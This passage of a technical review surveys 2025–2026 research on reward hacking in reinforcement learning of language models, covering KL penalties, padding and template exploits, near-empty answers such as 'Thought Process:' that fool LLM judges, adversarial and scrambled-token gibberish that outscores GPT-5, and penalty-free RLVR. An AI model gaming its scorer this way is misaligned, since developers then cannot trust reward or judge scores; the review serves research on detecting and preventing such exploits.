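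| Guidance magnifies small errors near a word | Discreteness | The paraphrasing model of Buzzard |
| The scorer receives blends of words that were not in its training data | Discreteness | The average embeddings studied by Tejaswi and colleagues |
| One changed token reverses the meaning or removes the effect | Discreteness | "now" and "not"; token swaps by Thompson and colleagues |
| The most probable text is empty or repetitive | Likelihood as a measure of realism | Empty translations and GPT-2's loops |
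| Gibberish is improbable but possible, so a high score can outweigh the prior | Likelihood as a measure of realism | The fooling text that Dathathri and colleagues warned about |
| The policy writes texts that the reference model would practically never produce | Changing weights | Stiennon and colleagues' summaries at about 250 nats |

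## 2025 to 2026: what reward exploits look like with and without the language prior

A language model that learns only from scores is unlikely to stumble on high-scoring gibberish. If this protection is real, recently tuned policies should mostly exploit their scorers in readable text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 largely fit that prediction, but some policies collapsed into nearly empty answers. One group of researchers also trained a policy to produce high-scoring gibberish by scrambling the words in its output before scoring them.

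### Padding, reassurance and templates

Padding often starts with a reward model that has learned to reward length itself. Miao and colleagues attribute overcautious answers to the same kind of error, and also mention answers that have the style of a good response but no substance. In their view, a KL penalty reduces such exploits but restricts the policy too much because it applies to every token.

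In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) describe a series of exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The same model also judged each line against what the person had actually said, giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including all the information. The weight on the KL penalty was 0.001 according to the main text and 0.01 according to the appendix.

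The judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning first. But the lines turned into long monologues, full of repeated reassurance and excessive politeness. Some repeated the previous speaker word for word, and some offered several alternative replies in brackets. These tricks make sense because a reply that says more is more likely to include whatever the person said, and the completeness score doesn't penalize the rest. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

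Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones. The untuned model had a win rate of 36.5 per cent, but the models trained on the judge's scores never won.

The average log probability that the tuned models gave the real lines also fell, from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. This measure shows how rarely the models would produce what people said. Gandhi and colleagues take it as a sign that the models' lines are very unlikely in human conversation, but a model that answered everything with "That sounds nice", which people often say, would also score badly. The annotators' choices are better evidence that the models' lines were unnatural.

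Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, looked for broken text more directly. They tuned Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Their reward models learned from simulated labelers who usually preferred a lie to the truth if a lie detector had missed the lie. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.15. GPT-4o then rated batches of responses for unusual punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and separately for formulaic style.

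The Llama models rarely produced broken text. Their responses often opened with "Certainly" and closed by offering more information. The smallest Qwen model opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, so the template seems to have earned reward regardless of the content.

How surprising this is depends on whether the 0.15 is a total for the response or an average per token. If it is a total in nats, the policy could always open with "Unfortunately" only if the reference model already did so at least 86 per cent of the time. If it is an average per token, a 50-token response has room for 7.5 nats, so the policy could always use an opening that the reference model used once in 1,800 responses.

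Readable exploits can also spread widely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tuned models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The spread to the reasoning is plausible because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the response.

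Their remedy has a second language model read samples during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. Baldo and colleagues report that this allowed longer training and improved performance. The method works only if a language model can recognize and describe the bad habits, which should be easier with padding than with strange strings of tokens.

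### Nearly empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a policy that stopped answering questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers, using a KL penalty weight of 0.01. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct received each question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and returned a yes or a no.

During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26 per cent of the policy's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:" and another 3 per cent contained only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of the responses correct.

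The generative prior did little to prevent this because many good answers begin with those words, so the policy only had to learn to stop early. As an illustration, suppose the reference model opens with "Thought Process:" once in 1,000 responses and then stops immediately once in a million of those cases. Always doing so has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.21 points, while the judge awards 0.9 points on average. Under these assumptions, the empty answer beats honest work for any model that would get fewer than about 69 per cent of the questions right. (The actual run also rescaled the rewards, which would shift this threshold.)

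Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
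| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges are old by late 2026, but the comparison within the Qwen family is still interesting because the 72-billion-parameter judge did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, the large Qwen judge accepted 87.6 per cent of the near-empty responses to a set of school arithmetic problems when it was given the question, and none when it wasn't. Leaving out the question helped less on one of the two sets of general reasoning questions, where the acceptance rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

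The flaw was fairly easy to fix. The researchers took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1 per cent of the near-empty responses.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. After about 30 rounds of training, a Qwen2.5-7B policy was writing empty responses or just a couple of line breaks. With a second reward model, trained without labelled examples, exploits appeared much later. Empty responses may have scored well because they contain no wrong steps, but the paper's comparison doesn't test this.

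These policies resemble the silent teacher of 2024, except that KL divergence rose sharply in both collapses, so a developer monitoring it would have had a warning. If the plotted KL divergence is an average per token, short responses could account for part of the rise. For example, a total of 20 nats averages 0.04 per token in a 500-token answer and 5 per token in a 4-token answer.

### Training a policy to find errors

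The exploits so far appeared by accident. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to look for them. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second opinion $r_2$. As long as the target scored a response above the untuned model's average for that prompt, the policy received

$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda \, r_2(x, y)$$

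with $\lambda$ set to 8, 10 or 12. At $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 with both models earns −9. A response that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the other model earns 20.5. The policy therefore looks mainly for text that the second model rates as terrible and the target rates as slightly better than usual.

Four annotators judged 50 samples for each method. An attack succeeded if they preferred an ordinary response that the target had scored lower than the attack's. For comparison, the researchers also tuned policies in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

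| Target reward model | Trained to attack | Trained too long | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

Each reward model had its own weakness, and attacks on one transferred weakly or not at all to the others. AI judges sometimes made the same errors as the reward model under attack. Against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, annotators counted 83 per cent of the attacks as successful, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge counted only 24 per cent.

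Later papers describe these exploits as human-readable, which is true of the repeated prompts and the missing punctuation. But the gibberish in the middle of long text shows that a policy can start from a fluent model and still learn to write nonsense. This policy was unusual, though, because the second term rewarded it for writing badly. In a test with a simulated gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found that policies merely trained too long often wrote high-quality responses with only minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

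Adding about 1,000 successful attacks to the reward model's training data, as examples of bad responses, made it more robust. After two rounds, the method that had found these attacks no longer found any that succeeded. Ordinary tuning against the improved reward models could also run two to three times as long before quality fell.

### Scrambling the policy's words

The attack policies still wrote in a language that their reward models could score as ordinary text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage with a fixed code. They drew one random permutation of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used it throughout training:

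1. The policy writes a response.
2. The permutation replaces each token with another, always the same one, so a fluent answer becomes a jumble.
3. The reward model scores the jumble as a response to the original prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's original tokens more probable if their scrambled version scored above the average for that prompt.

The researchers used no KL penalty. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They tested the policy on 100 prompts, with eight responses to each.

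| Text | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Scrambled policy before training | −18.15 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 |
| Scrambled policy after training | 43.78 |

After training, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages, and it scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

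The result also held with a second scrambling method and a second reward model. In the second method, Qwen3-8B wrote the responses and the researchers decoded its token IDs with Llama's vocabulary, which turned them into different words. This policy reached a mean reward of 33.64. Under a Qwen-based reward model, the two scrambling methods scored 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5.

At least two recent reward models therefore give some gibberish high scores, and reinforcement learning can find it from the scores alone. The policy had to find particular patterns, because random tokens score low and these reward models don't overrate unfamiliar text in general.

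It is less clear why the patterns work. In the version with Qwen's token numbers, Zhang and colleagues truncated responses and scored what was left. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 scored more than 30. They conclude that the effect depends on length. But truncation also removes the ending, so the last 256 tokens may matter because of what they contain. Removing tokens from the beginning instead would help separate the two explanations.

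### A different prior

It is tempting to read this as a search without a generative prior, but scrambling only relabels the tokens. If $\Phi$ is the permutation, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\Phi\pi \,\|\, \Phi\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\Phi\pi$ is the distribution of the policy's token sequences after scrambling. The search still has a strong prior, but it now favours scrambled English. Whatever token replaces "the" appears as often as "the" does in ordinary text. This may be why the untrained policy scored lower than random tokens, which have no such regularities. Readable answers become almost impossible to reach, because the policy would have to write exactly the gibberish that the permutation turns into English.

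The high scores still matter for ordinary tuning. The gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. If an unscrambled policy always returns one such string of 2,048 tokens, and each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference model, the policy's KL divergence is about 14,100 nats. Its value under the full objective is then higher than that of a policy that earns GPT-5's score at a negligible KL divergence only if $\beta$ is below about 0.002.

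However, the strings are repetitive, which can make later tokens much easier to predict. If the average surprise were only 1 nat per token, the total would be 2,048 nats and the threshold would rise to about 0.013. The surprise figures are invented, and we can't tell from the paper's text samples which is closer to the truth.

Without a KL penalty, this gibberish scores higher than GPT-5's answers whether or not the policy's words are scrambled. Only its starting point would then keep an unscrambled policy away from such strings.

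### The missing control run

Zhang and colleagues report no run with the same policy unscrambled and unpenalized, so their experiment can't show whether a normal starting point prevents the policy from reaching gibberish or only delays it.

Existing evidence is mixed on whether heavily optimized policies keep producing readable text. The GPT-2 policy of 2019 started with fluent English and ended up producing gibberish when Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, but its scorer was a simple review classifier. The overoptimized summaries of 2020 were strange but still understandable. Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policies stayed mostly readable, but their runs lasted only 150 to 240 steps and may have included a penalty.

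The nearest modern comparison is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained an unscrambled Llama-3.1-8B policy against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, first without a KL penalty and then with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar exploitation in every case, which suggests that the penalty made little difference. However, the comparison plots only the two judges' scores, and a low score from the stronger judge could result from either padding or gibberish.

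A proper control would repeat the scrambling experiment with the same Llama model, reward model, 10,000 training prompts and learning rate, again with no penalty, and change only the permutation. Two more runs would show the effect of adding a penalty.

| Words scrambled | KL penalty | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Whether training can reach high-scoring gibberish (done) |
| No | No | Whether starting from fluent text is enough to prevent it |
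| No | Yes | How much a penalty adds to a fluent start |
| Yes | Yes | Whether a penalty limits exploits when the prior favours gibberish |

Reward alone would not be enough to compare these runs. People would need to read the responses without knowing which run they came from, and the frozen Llama model could be used to measure how improbable the text had become. Repeating the runs with several random seeds and permutations would show whether the outcome depends on luck.

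If the unscrambled policy began to write gibberish, the fluent start would only have delayed the failure. If its responses stayed readable and its reward levelled off well below 43.78, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that the fluent start protects against the failure, because a longer run might still produce gibberish.

To help resolve that doubt, researchers could teach the unscrambled model to imitate some of the gibberish that the scrambled policy found, then resume training without a penalty. If the model kept producing the gibberish and earning the same high scores, that would show that it was capable of the exploit and had failed to find it on its own because of where its search began.

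## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty

The scrambling experiment did not show whether a policy that starts from fluent text stays readable without a penalty on drift. Since 2025, many developers have trained such policies with little or no penalty, but on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. These runs therefore test whether the policy stays readable when its reward comes from a rule, which is much harder to exploit than a reward model.

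### Why developers dropped the penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a response if its final answer matches the known solution, or if its code passes a set of tests. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and training compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

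If 4 of 16 responses are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open recipe that removes GRPO's KL penalty. The recipe raised the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B from near 0 to 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The paper briefly argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from the initial model.

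That explains why a penalty would get in the way. Removing it is safe mainly because of how answers are scored. The researchers rewrote their problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can check easily. Gibberish that doesn't end in the right integer counts as wrong. The researchers didn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. Their comparison starts from plain GRPO, which scores 30 per cent, and adds five other changes one at a time.

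Response length is another reason to drop the penalty. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that PPO subtracts the penalty at every token, so the total may discourage long responses. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence adds up to 0.5 nats over a 50-token summary and 100 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty for the longer response is 5 points, while a right answer earns only 1.

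A KL penalty also discourages correct answers that the reference model rarely gives. Critics objected in 2022 that this sacrifices quality for typicality, and there is less reason to accept that tradeoff when a reliable checker is available. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

### A penalty with a moving reference

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, probably the best-known model from this kind of training, with a KL penalty weight of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model with the current policy to give the policy more room to explore. They started from a pretrained model and used only reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

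Replacing the reference model removes any fixed limit on drift. Suppose that each stretch of training reaches the best policy for its own reference model. The first stretch multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. The result is the reference model for the second stretch, which multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $n$ stretches,

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{n\, r(y)/\beta}$$

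This is the best policy for the original reference model with $\beta$ divided by $n$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches, so in this idealized case the penalty for moving away from the original model had 1/26 of its stated weight.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, study a more gradual version for training with a reward model. They note that PPO usually has two separate restraints, a KL penalty towards the initial model $\pi_0$ and a limit on each update that holds the policy near its current version $\pi_t$. As these two models move apart, fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues penalize divergence from each, which amounts to one penalty towards a blend:

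$$\pi_{\text{blend}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary penalty, and at $\alpha = 0$ the reference moves with the policy. For values in between, repeating the ideal update with a fixed reward leads to the best policy under the ordinary penalty with weight $\alpha\beta$, so the blend still limits drift, but more loosely.

On a helpfulness task, a language model judge preferred standard PPO to the untuned model in 80.9 per cent of comparisons. Two versions with the blended penalty won 88.4 and 90.4 per cent. He and colleagues think that whether to use the reference penalty depends on the task, and cite verifiable rewards as a case where developers can omit it.

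### Clipped updates

Without a KL penalty, the policy still starts as a fluent model and learns from its own samples. Most recipes also clip the updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2, before the policy draws new samples. With that factor, a token at 1 per cent can rise to about 1.2 per cent between rounds of sampling.

*DAPO* reports that the policy's entropy fell quickly in initial runs, until its responses to some questions were nearly identical. The paper suggests that clipping held back unlikely tokens too much, and it raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio to 1.28. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) makes the same change to preserve variety during prolonged training.

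Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not the total change over many rounds. At a factor of 1.28 per round, a token's probability can rise from one in a million to more than one in two in 54 rounds, if the policy samples the token often enough for training to reinforce it. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, allowed a factor of 11, so the same rise can happen in six rounds.

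### RL's Razor

Training a policy on its own samples may help keep it close to the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They trained other copies to imitate example answers to the same prompts.

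They trained models with dozens of settings for each method and tested them on unrelated skills. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier performance, while the imitation-trained models lost a lot of it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test in which many solutions are equally good. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and counted any even digit as a correct label for an even one. With reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct labels, while with imitation it had to match one arbitrary set. The network had also learned to recognize clothing, and they measured how much of this it forgot.

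The KL divergence on the digit task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit, regardless of training method. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted it much less well, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out the correct labels with the lowest possible divergence and trained a network to imitate them. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on where training ends up rather than on the method used.

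The $R^2$ for the language models was only 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates. Lambert quotes only the higher figure in his lecture on regularization.

Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples and also makes wrong answers less probable. A further experiment on the chemistry questions tested these two features separately. A version that only reinforced correct samples stayed about as close to the starting policy as full GRPO did. A method that made wrong answers less probable but took all its examples from other sources behaved like imitation. Training on the policy's own samples therefore seems to explain why reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting policy than imitation does.

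The theory, like Beirami and colleagues' threshold method, starts from the fact that keeping only a model's correct responses gives the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the model. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20 per cent of the time and by method B 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only the correct responses gives A two-thirds of the probability and B one-third, at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. A policy that always used B would also be correct, but its divergence would be 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence.

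A KL penalty also gives this policy as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the theorem describes an unpenalized run that behaves as if it had a tiny penalty. Real runs can depart from this behavior. For example, if a policy has one adjustable logit for each response, an exact gradient step raises A's logit twice as much as B's because the policy samples A twice as often. A's share then grows beyond two-thirds. The nearly identical responses in the early *DAPO* runs look more like this shift toward one response than like the policy in the theorem.

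The theorem also concerns the divergence of the policy from the starting model, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. The difference mattered little in the digit test, where $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

"RL's Razor" tests only reliable rewards, which is the larger gap for the comparison with image search. A preference for nearby solutions offers no protection if the nearest high-scoring response is an exploit. It would favour simple exploits, such as stopping after "Thought Process:", over unusual token strings, and this is roughly what happens in recent policies trained against flawed scorers. The preference is also not always strong enough to keep text readable, since the GPT-2 policy of 2019 ended up producing gibberish even though it was trained on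 its own samples.

### Mixed languages and odd reasoning

A rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to clear reasoning and to garbled text that reaches the same result. In theory, even a tiny KL penalty with a fixed reference model would favour whichever of the two the model wrote more often at the start of training. Without a penalty, nothing pulls the language back after it drifts. A moving reference has much the same weakness, because the drifted language soon becomes likely under the reference too.

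DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may have occurred because the model's pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. If so, switching between them was probably never very unlikely under the prior.

DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language became steadily more mixed during training without this reward. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. Mixing languages may have helped a little with code, or adding any second goal may take something away from the first. The effect was small, and the test covered only one model.

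They also began DeepSeek-R1's training with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After this step it scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME, compared with 77.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0, and the finished model reached 79.8. The finished model had more training of other kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readable reasoning, but it does show that such reasoning didn't prevent high accuracy.

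Some of the drift was in style. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. Accuracy jumped at about the same time, but the researchers also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, so the jump doesn't show that the word helped.

*DAPO* reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. The researchers attribute this to GRPO giving every response equal weight when it averages updates. A token in a 10,000-token response then counts a twentieth as much as one in a 500-token response, so training barely discouraged gibberish in long failed responses. Weighting all tokens equally made training more stable and raised the AIME score from 41 to 42. The gibberish was a by-product of training and didn't help with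 the task.

The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. The policy evidently still gave incoherent continuations enough probability to disrupt its output at those higher temperatures.

### New solutions or better odds

A policy that learns only from its own samples may also have trouble finding anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

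$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$ a model also gets credit for solutions it rarely finds. The table shows an invented example with two problems.

| Model | Success per attempt, easier problem | Success per attempt, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51.3% |

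Training has tripled the model's accuracy, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve the harder problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the untuned ones caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, with 128 attempts at each problem, an untuned 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its tuned version. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Models trained to imitate a stronger teacher did learn to solve new problems, which makes sense because their training examples came from the teacher rather than from their own samples.

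Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The untuned model had at least one valid derivation for 5 of 6 problems, and the tuned model for 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but they agree with the results for code, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

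Pass@k also can't show that a model is unable to produce a solution. A language model gives every string some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the untuned models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. With limits of that size, though, calling a solution "new" only means that the untuned model finds it less than about once in a thousand attempts.

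Making a model more reliable at each step of a task can also produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 10 to 90 per cent. The original model could manage each step some of the time, but it would complete the whole task once in 10 billion attempts. The tuned model would complete it 35 per cent of the time.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across the benchmarks, more questions went from at least one verified success to none after tuning than from none to at least one. Some questions did gain a success, so the limit isn't absolute. In some tuned models, the choice of each token became less certain on average, while the final answers became less varied.

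Other researchers hope that longer training will find more solutions if the policy's outputs stay varied. *Scaling Up RL* takes this approach, but it also borrows a rule from *DAPO* that skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because GRPO can't learn from a group with identical rewards. The model therefore learns nothing directly from problems it never solves. Progress on them has to carry over from easier problems, as it did when Black and colleagues' image generator learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike.

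Guo and colleagues' description of their own model fits both sides. They credit reinforcement learning with the emergence of new reasoning strategies, but they also say that pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code had already enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

The evidence favours re-weighting for the runs that Yue and colleagues tested, but most of those models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and are old by late 2026. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many turns might let models improve further. Their results describe how RLVR worked in 2025 but don't establish a limit on the method.

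### A starting point and a penalty

A prior used only as a starting point determines which responses training samples first, but not which policy scores best. If the policy finds an exploit, training reinforces it and nothing pulls the policy back, and a longer run has more chances to find one. A fixed KL penalty changes which policy is best, so it keeps discouraging exploits however long training runs, provided $\beta$ is large enough compared with the scorer's errors.

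With an accurate checker, starting from a pretrained model often seems to be enough, without a KL penalty. Lambert shows curves from a run without the penalty on OLMo-2, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. He calls this a healthy shape and says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

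When DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, which limited the problem as a stronger KL penalty might have. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models and trained for thousands of steps.

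### Penalties in 2026

Most detailed disclosures come from developers of open models. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up reinforcement learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. His own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, so the group left the penalty out of the final recipe.

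Developers of such agents now worry more about another kind of drift, in which the policy is trained on samples that don't quite match it. One program usually generates the responses and another updates the weights, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy may also change during a long task. In the TMax experiments, instability grew when an agent took more than 10 turns and didn't appear when it took fewer than 5.

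Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training versions of the model. One of them, DPPO, measures the disagreement by the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a token's probability is 0.00001 in one version and 0.00003 in the other, the ratio is 3, although the difference of 0.00002 hardly matters. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have a ratio of only 1.2, but their difference is 5,000 times as large.

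These limits keep training stable, but they don't keep the policy near the original language model, because the sampling version is a recent copy of the policy and drifts with it.
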